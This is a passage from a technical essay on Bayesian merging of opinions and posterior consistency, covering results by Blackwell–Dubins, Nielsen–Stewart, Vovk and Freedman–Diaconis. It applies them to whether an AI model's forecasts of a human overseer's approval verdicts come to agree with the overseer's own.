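The distance also does not have to shrink steadily. In an example from QuantEcon, there are five possible futures. M gives each probability 0.2, while H gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The first observation shows whether the future is one of the first two or one of the last three. The distance rises to 0.5 if it is one of the first two and falls to 0.17 if it is one of the last three. The expected distance after this observation is 0.23 under the overseer's forecast H and 0.30 under the model's forecast M, so both forecasts imply that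 the distance will grow on average before a second observation reveals the actual future.

On a particular question the effect can be much larger. Nielsen and Stewart give an example that can be adapted to two verdicts. Both forecasters assign probability ½ to approval in the first verdict. For the second, the overseer assigns approval probability 0.9 and the model assigns it 0.1, whatever the first verdict is. Both therefore assign probability ½ to the two verdicts matching. After one approval, the overseer's probability of a match is 0.9 and the model's is 0.1. Shared evidence pushes two forecasters apart on a question when it favours "yes" according to one and "no" according to the other, even if both reason well.

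### Consensus or polarization

Nielsen and Stewart's main result covers cases where absolute continuity fails. They assume only local absolute continuity, which a network satisfies if its output layer never assigns zero probability to a possible verdict.

The Lebesgue decomposition theorem splits any H into two parts, H = δH_a + (1 − δ)H_s, where H_a is absolutely continuous with respect to M, H_s is singular to M, and δ lies between 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart call δ the degree of absolute continuity. They prove that the overseer must give probability δ to strong merging and probability 1 − δ to the distance tending to 1, which they call polarization.

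One can picture the proof as tossing a coin that selects H_a with probability δ and H_s otherwise, with the selected part generating the judgments. If it is H_a, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If it is H_s, some event has probability one under H_s and zero under M, and no evidence can change either probability. The original theorem is the case δ = 1, and Kalai and Lehrer's converse also follows from the law. The law also rules out intermediate outcomes, so an overseer cannot coherently give positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever.

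Nielsen and Stewart's law fills a gap that Vovk complains about. He describes two forecasters who agree perfectly except about two events. The first forecaster gives one event a probability of one in a million and the other a probability of zero, and the second forecaster does the reverse. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to them. Under Nielsen and Stewart's law, each forecaster gives merging a probability of 0.999999, provided neither rules out a finite record that the other allows.

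Polarization in this technical sense can be almost impossible to notice. Suppose the overseer gives a 10% probability to approving exactly 80% of drafts in the long run, and otherwise treats all approval rates as equally likely. The model treats all rates, including 80%, as equally likely. Then δ is 0.9. If exactly 80% of the drafts do pass, the overseer becomes more and more confident in the 80% rate, and the whole-future distance equals that confidence.

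| Judgments | Approvals | Gap on the next judgment | Distance on the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.00006 | 0.92 |

These forecasters are polarizing, yet no one who used their forecasts for the next draft could tell them apart. They disagree about whether the long-run rate is exactly 80% or merely very close to it. The two forecasters who are certain of the rates 2/3 and 1/3 are also at distance 1, but they disagree about every draft. The law does not distinguish between these cases, so a whole-future distance near 1 is a poor indicator of practical trouble.

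Nielsen and Stewart use the law to argue against the view that rational people who share evidence must end up agreeing. They argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. It relates one person's beliefs to another's, and in large spaces of possibilities there is no single distribution with respect to which every other is absolutely continuous. It is also a strange measure of closeness. It fails if one person gives an event probability 0.000001 and the other gives it zero, but it can still hold if they give the event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. They conclude that the classic guarantee of consensus depends more on this strong assumption than on Bayesian learning.

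This argument is persuasive when both forecasters are people. It is weaker when one is a machine, because the designer of M needs only to give M enough hypotheses to bring δ close to 1, not to show that rationality demands compatibility with the overseer. The remaining objection is that nobody can write down H or, therefore, calculate δ.

### Countable additivity and dishonest forecasters

The theorem also assumes that all probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's axioms for personal probability guarantee this only for finite lists. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that merging can fail without countable additivity.

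In a simplified form of their example, the overseer treats every verdict as a fair coin toss. The model gives weight ½ to the same belief and weight ½ to the hypothesis that the overseer will behave like a fair coin up to some draft and then reject everything. Under the second hypothesis, the change is certain to come, but the model gives probability zero to its coming at any particular draft. Such a belief violates countable additivity, because infinitely many zeros cannot add up to one, but it is consistent with finite additivity.

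The model's two hypotheses fit any finite record equally well, because the probability that the change has already come is zero, so their weights stay at ½ each. The overseer is certain of approving infinitely often, while the model assigns this probability ½, and the distance remains ½ forever. This happens even though M assigns every event at least half the probability H does, which would be more than enough to guarantee eventual agreement if the beliefs were countably additive.

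Pomatto and colleagues show that, when each judgment has finitely many possible outcomes, M merges with every H that is absolutely continuous with respect to it if and only if M is not a mixture of two different distributions that agree on every finite record. Every countably additive distribution meets this condition, and so do some that are not countably additive. The model is likely to meet it, because a network that forecasts one judgment at a time determines the probabilities of finite records, and these extend to the infinite future in only one countably additive way. A person's short-run forecasts may not determine their views about the distant future. For example, an overseer might feel sure that their standards will change some day and yet consider every particular date negligibly likely.

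The same paper connects merging with the problem of detecting a forecaster who bluffs. Suppose a vendor offers a company a model M and claims to know how the overseer will judge. The company announces a test in advance, which specifies for each possible M the finite records that would lead to rejection. The test should be fair, meaning that a vendor who knows the distribution of the verdicts and reports it honestly passes with a probability of at least, say, 95%. The question is whether a vendor who knows nothing can pass too.

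If the vendor may announce any belief that Savage's axioms permit, then for any fair test, an ignorant vendor can randomize its choice of M so that it passes with probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever the overseer later does. The proof treats this as a game against nature. A vendor who knew nature's choice could pass by reporting it or a suitable substitute, and a minimax theorem turns this into a single randomized strategy that works against every choice.

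If the vendor may announce only beliefs for which the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion holds, there is a fair test that no ignorant vendor can be sure of passing. For instance, the company can reject M if the overseer starts with a run of approvals so long that M gave it a probability below 5%. If the vendor picks M at random from finitely many models, a long enough run would make the company reject M whichever model the vendor picked.

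This is a weak safeguard. A vendor who announces the uniform prior over approval rates fails the test only if the overseer approves all of the first 20 drafts, since M assigns that run probability 1/21. If the overseer approves 65% of drafts, the chance of that run is about 0.0002, so the ignorant vendor would almost certainly pass. Pomatto and colleagues cite stronger tests for countably additive forecasts, and ignorant forecasters fail those tests on all but a topologically small set of sequences. They prove that no fair test can do as well for the whole class of beliefs that merge.

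## Agreement about only the next judgments, and what it loses

An overseer who wants to know how many of the next hundred drafts will pass does not need the model to agree about the long-run approval rate. Kalai and Lehrer studied a weaker standard alongside strong merging. M merges weakly with H if, with H-probability one, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the next d judgments goes to zero for every fixed d. The number d can be a hundred or a million, but it must stay the same as the record grows.

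Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relaxed the standard further to almost weak merging, under which the distance for the next d judgments goes to zero only on average over time. The forecasts may keep disagreeing badly at some moments forever, as long as those moments' share of the record shrinks to zero. Strong merging implies weak merging, which implies almost weak merging, but neither implication holds in reverse.

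### From the next judgment to any fixed number

Checking d = 1 is enough to establish weak merging, by a result of Lehrer and Smorodinsky that Leike reports. This is because we can turn M's forecast of the next hundred verdicts into H's by replacing M's one-step forecasts with H's, one verdict at a time. Each replacement changes the overall distribution by at most the gap the overseer expects at that step. If every expected gap is below 0.0001, the distance over a hundred verdicts is below 0.01. This argument doesn't extend to the whole future, because the sum of infinitely many gaps may be infinite even if each gap is tiny.

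Kalai and Lehrer also showed that M merges weakly with H if the step ratio of the likelihood ratio, Y_(t+1)/Y_t, tends to 1 with H-probability one. The step ratio is M's forecast for the verdict that actually came, divided by H's. To see why, suppose the forecasts differed by at least 0.1 infinitely often. Each time, some verdict would be at least 0.1 more probable under H than under M. That verdict would have a probability of at least 0.1 under H, and if it came, it would multiply Y_t by 0.9 or less. With H-probability one, such verdicts would come infinitely often, so the step ratio could not tend to 1.

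The converse is slightly weaker. If M merges weakly with H, the step ratio tends to 1 only in probability, which allows exceptions that become ever less likely. For example, suppose that from the second draft on, draft t is rejected with probability 1/t under H and 2/t under M. The gap is 1/t, which tends to 0, so M merges weakly with H. But under H, rejections never stop completely, and each one doubles Y_t because M always gives rejection twice the probability that H does.

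### An overseer with a fixed approval rate

Suppose the overseer is certain that they will approve each draft with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The model uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next draft an approval probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k approvals in n drafts. A uniform prior over approval rates gives the same forecast.

After 900 approvals in 1,000 drafts, the overseer's forecast is 0.9 and the model's is 901/1002, or about 0.8992. Under H, the share of approvals converges to 0.9 with probability one, and so does the model's forecast. The same argument works for any fixed rate, so this model merges weakly with every fixed-rate overseer, although no model can merge strongly with all of them.

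The distance on the whole future stays at 1 no matter how much data there is, because M gives probability zero to a long-run rate of exactly 0.9.

The disagreement grows gradually as the forecasts extend from the next draft to the whole future. The overseer's probability that the next 100 drafts all pass is 0.9^100, or about 2.7 in 100,000. The model's probability is (901/1002) × (902/1003) × … × (1000/1101), or about 4.1 in 100,000. The model's probability is higher, although its forecast for the next draft is lower, because each further approval would raise its forecast and leave the overseer's unchanged. The two probabilities differ by 0.000014, which hardly affects the total variation distance. But the model's is about 1.5 times the overseer's, which would matter to someone insuring against such a run.

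The table gives the approximate distance between the two forecasts after 900 approvals in 1,000 drafts.

| Verdicts ahead | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.93 |
| The whole future | 1 |

For long records with exactly 90% approvals, the distance depends mainly on the ratio of verdicts being forecast to verdicts already seen. When the two numbers are equal, the distance is about 0.17, whether they are a thousand or a million. In a typical record, the share of approvals differs slightly from 90%, which makes the distance somewhat larger. Weak merging here means that the forecasters agree well further into the future as the record grows, although at every moment they disagree almost completely about a sufficiently distant future.

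Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, calculate how much disagreement to expect along the way. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the overseer's expected value of the logarithm of the ratio of H's forecast to M's. Logarithms of successive ratios add up, so H's expected total divergence over n verdicts equals its expected value of ln(1/Y_n). Under Laplace's rule, Y_n is at least 1/(n + 1) for any fixed-rate overseer, so the expected total is at most ln(n + 1).

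Pinsker's inequality limits the squared gap between two forecasts to half their divergence. The expected sum of the squared gaps over the first million verdicts is therefore at most 6.9, so on average at most about 690 of those verdicts can have gaps of 0.1 or more. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't give designers a numerical limit like this.

### Errors that become rare but never stop

The same calculation applies well beyond Laplace's rule. Suppose M gives every record of length n at least a fraction c_n of H's probability, where c_n shrinks more slowly than an exponential. Ryabko and Hutter prove that the expected average gap under H then goes to zero. If c_n shrinks no faster than a power of n, the average gap itself goes to zero with H-probability one. Leike cites Lehrer and Smorodinsky's more general theorem that weak dominance guarantees almost weak merging.

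These conditions do not guarantee agreement at every step. In Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample, the overseer always approves. The model also predicts approval with certainty, except at drafts 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives approval probability 1/2. By the millionth draft there have been six exceptions, so Y_t has fallen only to 1/64 and the average gap is 0.000003. The forecasts merge almost weakly but not weakly, because the gap returns to 0.5 at every power of ten. Spacing the exceptions further apart can make Y_t fall arbitrarily slowly, so no rate of decline is slow enough to rule out such errors.

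A model whose errors follow such an exact schedule is artificial. A more natural example would be a model that treats each new product launch as unlike anything before it, while launches become rarer and the overseer approves the launch replies as usual.

Accepting rare errors makes it possible to learn about many more overseers. Ryabko and Hutter explain that a single predictor's forecasts can converge on average to the true ones for every stationary process, meaning every process whose statistical patterns don't change over time, but that no predictor's forecasts converge at every step for all of them. Almost weak merging may therefore be the best guarantee available for an overseer with stable but possibly complicated habits.

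Weak merging is also fragile, which matters to designers who build M by averaging hypotheses. Ryabko and Hutter find that a predictor that is good in one of several stronger senses can lose that property when it is averaged with another distribution.

For example, Laplace's rule merges weakly with an overseer who always approves, but it gives a million approvals in a row a probability of only about one in a million. The model with errors at powers of ten gives the same record a probability of 1/64. If a designer averages the two models with equal starting weights, the second has more than 15,000 times the weight of the first after those million approvals, and the combined forecast at draft 10,000,000 is almost exactly 0.5. The average therefore doesn't merge weakly with the overseer, even though Laplace's rule alone does. Giving H itself positive weight in the average avoids this problem,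 because M then dominates H.

Weak merging still requires some compatibility. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* concludes that the probability is zero that two priors drawn at random from the space of all priors have any chance of merging weakly. In a simplified version, where each forecaster's forecast after every possible record is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between their forecasts is 1/3 after a million verdicts, just as at the start.

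That paper challenges the assumption that people's priors will usually be compatible. The result matters less for a model built to suit the overseer than for one trained without regard to the overseer.

### What the weaker standards lose

The first loss is agreement about tail events. Suppose the overseer is certain they will approve every draft, but the model allows for a permanent reversal, after which the overseer rejects everything. If no reversal has happened before draft t, the model assigns probability 1/(t + 1) to one happening at that draft. The model's probability that the overseer is still approving after n drafts is then 1/(n + 1). This tends to zero as n grows, so the model assigns probability 1 to a reversal eventually happening.

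After 1,000 approvals, the model's probability of a reversal is 1/1002 for the next draft and about 0.09 for the next hundred drafts. Both numbers go to zero as approvals accumulate, and the model's and the overseer's forecasts merge weakly. But the model's probability that the overseer will one day reverse for good stays at one, while the overseer's stays at zero.

This disagreement matters if the company retires the overseer and issues verdicts by sampling from M, as in Johnston's proposal. After 1,000 approvals, the sampled verdicts have a 9% chance of switching permanently to rejection within a hundred drafts, and with probability one they eventually will. The retired overseer could predict the next verdict almost perfectly but would never have expected this switch. Strong merging would have ruled out this case.

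Plans that value the distant future can suffer in the same way, depending on how quickly they discount later rounds. If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the next 459 rounds carry more than 99% of the total weight, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. If payoffs also lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to one, two forecasters at distance D on those 459 rounds can differ about the plan's value by at most D + 0.01.

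Under weak merging, D goes to zero. The same argument with 688 rounds leaves out only 0.1% of the value, and more rounds leave out even less, so the difference between the two valuations also goes to zero. Leike proves this for every way of discounting with a bounded effective horizon, meaning that for any small share of the value, some fixed number of rounds always covers all but that share.

Suppose a plan in the reversal example earns one point for each approval. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 1 for the overseer, while for the model it is about 0.92 after 1,000 approvals and 0.999 after 100,000. If round k instead has weight 1/k², it takes about 99n further rounds after n approvals to cover 99% of the remaining weight, so the horizon grows in proportion to the number of past approvals. The plan's value is still 1 for the overseer, but it is about 1/2 for the model however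 many approvals have accumulated.

Game theorists often study players who discount the future at a fixed rate. Noguchi (2015) notes that weak merging is enough for players to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and that later work has mainly focused on weak merging. An overseer concerned with irreversible harm may have less reason to discount the future this way.

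Almost weak merging has a further weakness: the rare rounds with large errors may be the important ones. Leike shows that with a bounded effective horizon, almost weak merging makes valuations agree on average over time, but this average weights every round equally. In the example with errors at powers of ten, suppose a mistake on draft 1,000 does 1,000 times as much harm as one on an ordinary draft, a mistake on draft 10,000 does 10,000 times as much, and so on. Multiplying each gap by this relative harm gives an average of about 0.56 per draft over the first million drafts, and the average returns to that level at every later power of ten.

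Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A random check of 1,000 of the first million drafts has only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the six on which the model errs. A designer who knows which kinds of drafts make errors most harmful would do better to test those separately, even if they are a negligible share of the total.

### Bets that force agreement

All these guarantees hold only with H-probability one, and they require each person or model to have a single prior from which all later forecasts follow. Vovk avoids both restrictions by replacing the priors with a betting game. In each round, the two forecasters announce their forecasts of the whole remaining future. A bettor called Sceptic can then buy or sell tickets at the prices the forecasts imply. If the overseer forecasts a 0.7 chance that the next three drafts will all pass, a ticket that pays 1 if they do costs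 0.7.

Sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and may never go into debt. Sceptic discredits a forecaster if its money against that forecaster grows without limit. Vovk's first theorem is that Sceptic has a strategy that guarantees at least one of three outcomes, whatever the verdicts are: the distance between the two forecasts of the whole future goes to zero, Sceptic discredits the overseer, or Sceptic discredits the model.

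The strategy exploits disagreement between the two forecasters without assuming that either is right. Suppose the overseer's forecast for the next draft is 0.9 and the model's is 0.6. Sceptic bets that the overseer's forecast is too high and that the model's is too low, with the following results.

| Verdict | Money against the overseer | Money against the model | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
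| Approve | × 0.873 | × 1.310 | × 1.144 |
| Reject | × 2.139 | × 0.535 | × 1.144 |

Each bet is fair at the prices of the forecaster who accepts it, but the product of Sceptic's two capitals grows by 14% whatever the verdict. After 100 such rounds the product is about 710,000, so Sceptic has multiplied the capital held against at least one forecaster by more than 800. When the forecasters disagree about the distant future, Sceptic finds a number m for which their forecasts of the next m verdicts already differ enough, buys the corresponding tickets, and holds them for m rounds. If the whole-future distance does not go to zero, such opportunities keep recurring and the product grows without limit.

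Vovk's theorem suits human overseers better than the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does, because people seldom revise their expectations by conditioning a fixed prior, and Vovk's forecasters may change their forecasts in any way. But Vovk's theorem requires them to announce a complete forecast of the infinite future every round, which no person could do.

Being discredited can also be less serious than it sounds. In the example with Laplace's rule, a bettor who knows that the rate is 0.9 can bet against the model at its own odds. If 90% of the drafts pass, the bettor's money grows about 42-fold after 1,000 drafts and about 1,330-fold after a million. The money grows without limit, even though the model's forecasts for the next draft are excellent. The bettor profits from the model's small, lasting uncertainty about the rate.

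In earlier work, Vovk used the betting approach to derive explicit limits on how much forecasts of the next judgment alone can differ. With two possible verdicts, Sceptic can ensure that the sum of the squared gaps never exceeds the sum of the logarithms of the two capitals. If neither capital ever exceeds 1,000, the squared gaps add up to at most 13.8, so the forecasts can differ by 0.1 or more in at most 1,381 rounds. A company could run this test by asking the overseer for a forecast before each draft. If the gaps persist, the bets will also show whose forecasts are losing money.

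Vovk's second theorem drops the assumption that both forecasters learn the verdicts with certainty. This follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that evidence need never be certain. For example, an overseer might sometimes click the wrong button, so the forecasters can never be sure which verdict she intended for draft 5. The forecasts now cover the entire sequence, including past drafts, and Sceptic makes or loses money when the forecasts change.

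Some extra condition is necessary, because two forecasters who never change their forecasts can never lose money, however much they disagree. Vovk requires their forecasts to converge weakly. If they do, and Sceptic discredits neither forecaster, the total variation distance between the forecasts goes to zero.

In this theorem, "weakly" has its topological meaning, which differs from weak merging. The condition is that the two forecasters' probabilities converge for each fixed finite record, such as approval of drafts 1 and 2 and rejection of draft 3. This happens automatically when both forecasters see the verdicts, because after the verdict on draft 3 both give that record the same probability, either 0 or 1. Two forecasters who are certain of approval rates of 2/3 and 1/3 therefore meet the condition, even though they differ by 1/3 on every new draft. Weak merging instead concerns the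 next few judgments after the current record, so the judgments being compared change as the record grows.

Even for forecasts of the next judgment, the two notions can differ when the judgments are numerical scores. Suppose that after n drafts one forecaster is certain the next score will be 7, and the other is certain it will be 7 + 1/n. Their forecasts converge weakly in the topological sense, because the predicted scores become arbitrarily close. The total variation distance between the forecasts stays at 1, because the forecasters never give positive probability to the same score.

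### Which records bring agreement

Unlike the betting theorems, which apply to every record, the probabilistic theorems leave out an unspecified set of records to which H gives probability zero. Huttegger and colleagues identify exactly which records belong in that set for one form of weak merging. They assume that programs can compute H and M, that both give every finite record positive probability, and that H's expected value of ln(1/Y_t) stays below some finite bound as t grows.

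Under these assumptions, Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence of verdicts is Martin-Löf random for H exactly when, for every such M, the Kullback–Leibler divergences between H's and M's successive forecasts of the next judgment have a finite sum along the sequence. A finite sum implies that these forecasts converge. If a sequence violates one of the statistical laws that Martin-Löf's tests check, the sum is infinite for some compatible model.

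One direction follows from the same calculation as Ryabko and Hutter's bound. H's expected value of the total divergence equals the limit of its expected values of ln(1/Y_t), which is finite by assumption. A program can also approximate the total from below by adding its terms one at a time. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when every nonnegative quantity with these two properties is finite on it. For the other direction, Huttegger and colleagues show how to turn any such quantity into the divergences of a suitable model.

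If a program can also compute the least upper bound on the expected values, the corresponding sequences are those that are random in a weaker sense defined by Claus-Peter Schnorr. The Martin-Löf result also holds for forecasts of any fixed number of judgments. For Schnorr's version, Huttegger and colleagues prove only one direction of the equivalence when the forecasts cover more than one judgment, and leave the other open.

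The theorem makes "with H-probability one" more concrete for an overseer by requiring verdicts that obey every computable statistical law implied by the overseer's own beliefs. But its condition on M implies absolute continuity, so the theorem covers only pairs of H and M that already merge strongly. It doesn't cover Laplace's rule, because for an overseer with a fixed rate of 0.9, the expected value of ln(1/Y_t) grows without bound, like half the logarithm of t.

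## Priors that allow the truth and still miss it

An overseer who understands their own habits has an H close to T, the law that produces their judgments, so a model could come to agree with them simply by learning T. Statisticians have asked since the 1940s whether Bayesian learning recovers such a law, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of judgments the overseer gives.

A prior is *consistent* at T if, when judgments are drawn from T, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of T goes to 1 with probability one as judgments accumulate. A neighbourhood of T contains every hypothesis within some fixed distance of it, such as all approval rates between 0.64 and 0.66 when the true rate is 0.65. The classic results assume independent judgments that share one distribution, so a hypothesis here is a distribution for a single judgment.

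### What Doob's theorem promises

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, every prior is consistent at all truths except those in some set to which the prior gives probability zero. The online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) describes a Bayesian learner as "subjectively certain they will converge on the truth".

Under Doob's theorem, which failures count as negligible depends on the prior. A prior that puts all its weight on the approval rates 0.6 and 0.8 is guaranteed to be consistent at those two rates, but it may fail at every other. A prior that spreads its weight smoothly gives each single rate probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency at any particular rate, such as 0.65. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, accept that someone whose prior expresses what they really believe can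 ignore failures of prior probability zero. But people often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, and they need to know for which truths it fails.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, describe truths that the theorem does cover when programs can compute the prior and the hypotheses. If the data reveal the truth in the limit, as they do for a long-run approval rate, a computable form of consistency holds at every truth that is Schnorr random for the prior, meaning that it passes a family of computable tests for being a typical draw from the prior. A rate of exactly 0.65 fails those tests under a uniform prior because a program can calculate it, so this sharper result doesn't cover it either.

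### Finitely many options

Other arguments cover approve-or-reject verdicts with a fixed rate. Diaconis and Freedman explain that when a judgment has finitely many possible values, a prior is consistent at T if it gives every neighbourhood of T positive probability.

Suppose a prior gives a probability of one in a million to approval rates between 0.64 and 0.66 and puts the rest on exactly 0.8. After 650 approvals in 1,000 drafts, every rate between 0.64 and 0.66 fits this record more than 10^26 times better than 0.8 does. That far outweighs the initial odds of about a million to one against those rates, and a smaller starting probability would only delay the result.

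This safety depends on the overseer having a single approval rate. If the rate can differ between kinds of draft, and the number of kinds is unlimited, then each observation records both a kind and a verdict, which together have infinitely many possible values. The failures described next can then occur even though the overseer only approves or rejects.

### A prior that learns the wrong distribution

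Suppose the AI redrafts each reply until the overseer accepts it, and the judgment is the number of attempts this took. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, T is the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the average reply takes four attempts. Diaconis and Freedman report that Freedman constructed a prior for this case in 1963 that gives every neighbourhood of T positive probability. Yet with T-probability one, the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which three attempts in four succeed.

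Freedman (1963) proved a stronger result in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*. If T gives positive probability to infinitely many values, then for any wrong distribution, some prior leads the posterior to it.

The original construction is intricate, but a simpler prior with the same behaviour can be built from two that Kleijn (2016) describes in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*. Let Q be the wrong distribution, with parameter 3/4. The other hypotheses are capped versions of T. The one with cap m excludes counts above m and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Its total variation distance from T is (3/4)^m, which is only 0.003 for a cap of 20, so every neighbourhood of T contains capped hypotheses.

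A reply that takes 18 attempts rules out every cap below 18, so the surviving hypotheses have higher caps as the record grows. They fit the data better than Q does, by a factor of about 9 per judgment, but the result also depends on their prior weight. The table compares two choices of prior weight for the lowest surviving cap, relative to Q's.

| Judgments | Typical largest count | How much better the survivor fits than Q | Weight if cap m gets 10^(−2^m) | Weight if cap m gets 2^(−m) |
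|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^−1,024 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 18 | 10^96 | 10^−262,144 | 0.000004 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10^954 | 10^−67,108,864 | 0.00000001 |

With the steep weights, the posterior settles on Q because the evidence never makes up for the survivors' small prior probability. It settles on T when the same hypotheses have the gentle weights. An overseer who correctly expects a quarter of replies to pass on the first attempt would see the first model's forecast approach three quarters and stay there.

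Freedman attributed the failure to the fact that any finite record gives information about only finitely many values, while the learner has to draw conclusions about all of them. A prior with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" can therefore go badly wrong. The steep weights are such a prejudice because they give long runs of attempts almost no probability unless Q is true.

### What "typical" means

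Freedman showed in 1965 that such failures are typical in a topological sense. When the data are counts with no upper limit, the pairs of prior and truth for which the posterior converges to the truth form a set of the *first category*, meaning that countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with none of the set's points.

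Kleijn's account of the proof explains the failures. Every prior has others close to it that contain only finitely many hypotheses, and all but one of those hypotheses give some count zero probability. If T gives every count positive probability, each excluded count eventually turns up, and the posterior puts all its weight on the one remaining hypothesis, however far that is from T. For most pairs of T and prior, in the topological sense, the posterior never settles, because the expected probability it gives to any open set of hypotheses, however small, comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

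"Typical" here means true outside a first-category set, and such a set can still have probability one. For example, the infinite sequences of approvals and rejections with a stable long-run approval rate form a first-category set, yet an overseer with a fixed approval rate produces such a sequence with probability one. Freedman's theorem is compatible with Doob's for the same reason, since the truths at which a given prior succeeds can form a first-category set and still have prior probability one.

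Learning can also fail when the prior and the truth are both computable. Huttegger and colleagues prove that if a program can enumerate an open region of priors and truths, the region contains a computable pair for which learning fails. Under the prior in that pair, learning still succeeds for every truth that is Schnorr random with respect to that prior.

Kleijn thinks Freedman's theorem justifies only the conclusion that a condition on the prior is missing. This seems right for a designer, who picks a prior deliberately and has no reason to care what most priors do.

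### Consistency as agreement between Bayesians

Bayesians who follow de Finetti and Savage reject the idea of a true T, so Diaconis and Freedman restated consistency for them as a claim about agreement. That claim is close to the question of when M matches H.

Suppose the overseer and the model consider the same possible distributions for a single judgment, but each may have any prior over them. Under mild continuity conditions, the model's prior is consistent at every truth if and only if every overseer, whatever their prior, is certain that their forecasts and the model's will merge. "Merge" has its topological meaning here, which for approve-or-reject verdicts amounts to weak merging.

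Diaconis and Freedman note that two priors from the Dirichlet family, which is often used to learn a whole distribution, usually lack the absolute continuity that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires. Consistency is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's, but it does not require the overseer's prior to meet that condition. For example, a uniform prior over approval rates is consistent at every rate, which is why Laplace's rule merges weakly with every fixed-rate overseer.

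A designer who doesn't know H could therefore aim for a consistent prior. Under the steep prior in the table, which isn't consistent, an overseer who is certain that each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4 is also certain that the model's forecasts for the next judgment will end up at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the overseer's own.

### Whether anyone would use such a prior

According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians tend to respond to the 1963 example with "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." Kleijn adds that one has to know T to construct the prior. The steep weights in the table do look contrived.

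Freedman had also proposed a remedy, the *tail-free* prior. In its simplest version, the learner assigns probabilities as if breaking up a stick of length one. It breaks off a random share of the stick to get the probability of the count 1, then a random share of what remains to get the probability of the count 2, and so on. The shares are independent, and each can have any distribution that gives every interval between 0 and 1 positive probability, provided that the expected shares add up to infinity.

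In the redrafting case, the k-th share is the chance that the overseer accepts the k-th attempt after rejecting all the earlier ones. The model therefore learns a separate acceptance rate for each attempt, and each is a safe two-option problem. Out of 1,000 replies, about 250 pass on the first attempt, and with a uniform prior the model estimates that rate at 251/1,002, or about 0.25. Only about 75 replies reach a tenth attempt, so the estimate for that attempt is rougher, but the model's beliefs about long runs can't distort its estimates for short ones.

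Tail-free priors are consistent at every truth. They are also flexible, since the learner can specify almost any beliefs about the first thousand counts and use stick-breaking only for the rest. Diaconis and Freedman note that one can approximate any prior this way.

However, a small change can undo this remedy. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) showed that mixing a tail-free prior with a single extra hypothesis can produce an inconsistent prior. Such mixtures resemble the priors that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing hypotheses, so they are not contrived.

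This complicates the earlier suggestion of adding the overseer's stated forecasts to the model's hypotheses with a weight of 1%. If the judgments are open-ended and the overseer predicts them badly, the posterior could in principle shift toward the added hypothesis even though it is false.

Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example uses a prior that a practising statistician had proposed. Suppose the overseer gives numerical scores that scatter symmetrically around a central value, and the model has to estimate that centre when the shape of the scatter is unknown. The prior for the centre is standard normal. The prior for the shape is a Dirichlet prior, made symmetric. Its base distribution, which is roughly the model's initial guess at the shape, is the Cauchy, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

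The true density of the scatter has three peaks, with the highest at the centre and a lower one on each side. An overseer who gives mostly middling scores, with clusters of very high and very low ones, might produce such a pattern. Diaconis and Freedman prove that for some densities of this kind, the estimate does not approach the true centre, 0. With many scores, it lies near some wrong value γ or near −γ, each with probability close to 1/2. The mean or median of the scores would approach the centre.

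The failure arises because, for these densities, the model ends up estimating the centre almost as if the scatter were Cauchy. The likelihood of a candidate centre c is then the product of 1/(1 + (x − c)²) over all scores x. Diaconis and Freedman explain the effect with an example in which half the scores are +2 and half are −2. Each score contributes a factor of 1/5 to the likelihood of a centre of 0. For a centre of √3, about 1.73, the geometric mean of the factors is 1/4 because that centre fits the scores at +2 so well, and after 100 scores its likelihood is about five billion times that of 0.

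By symmetry, −1.73 fits equally well, so a small imbalance in the scores decides between the two. If 52 of the 100 scores are +2, the centre 1.73 is about 38,000 times as likely as −1.73. As the balance shifts back and forth over time, the estimate keeps jumping between the two centres. Diaconis and Freedman get their three-peaked density by smoothing out this two-value case.

One objection is that a Dirichlet prior generates only discrete distributions, so it never really allowed for a smooth density. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the prior still gives positive probability to every open set around that density. They add that a Dirichlet prior gives every particular distribution probability zero, so one can always find some feature that distinguishes a troublesome truth from typical draws from the prior. Andrew Barron, in a comment published with their paper, argues instead that the Dirichlet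 is a poor choice of prior because it makes the observed data exponentially less likely than any single product distribution does.

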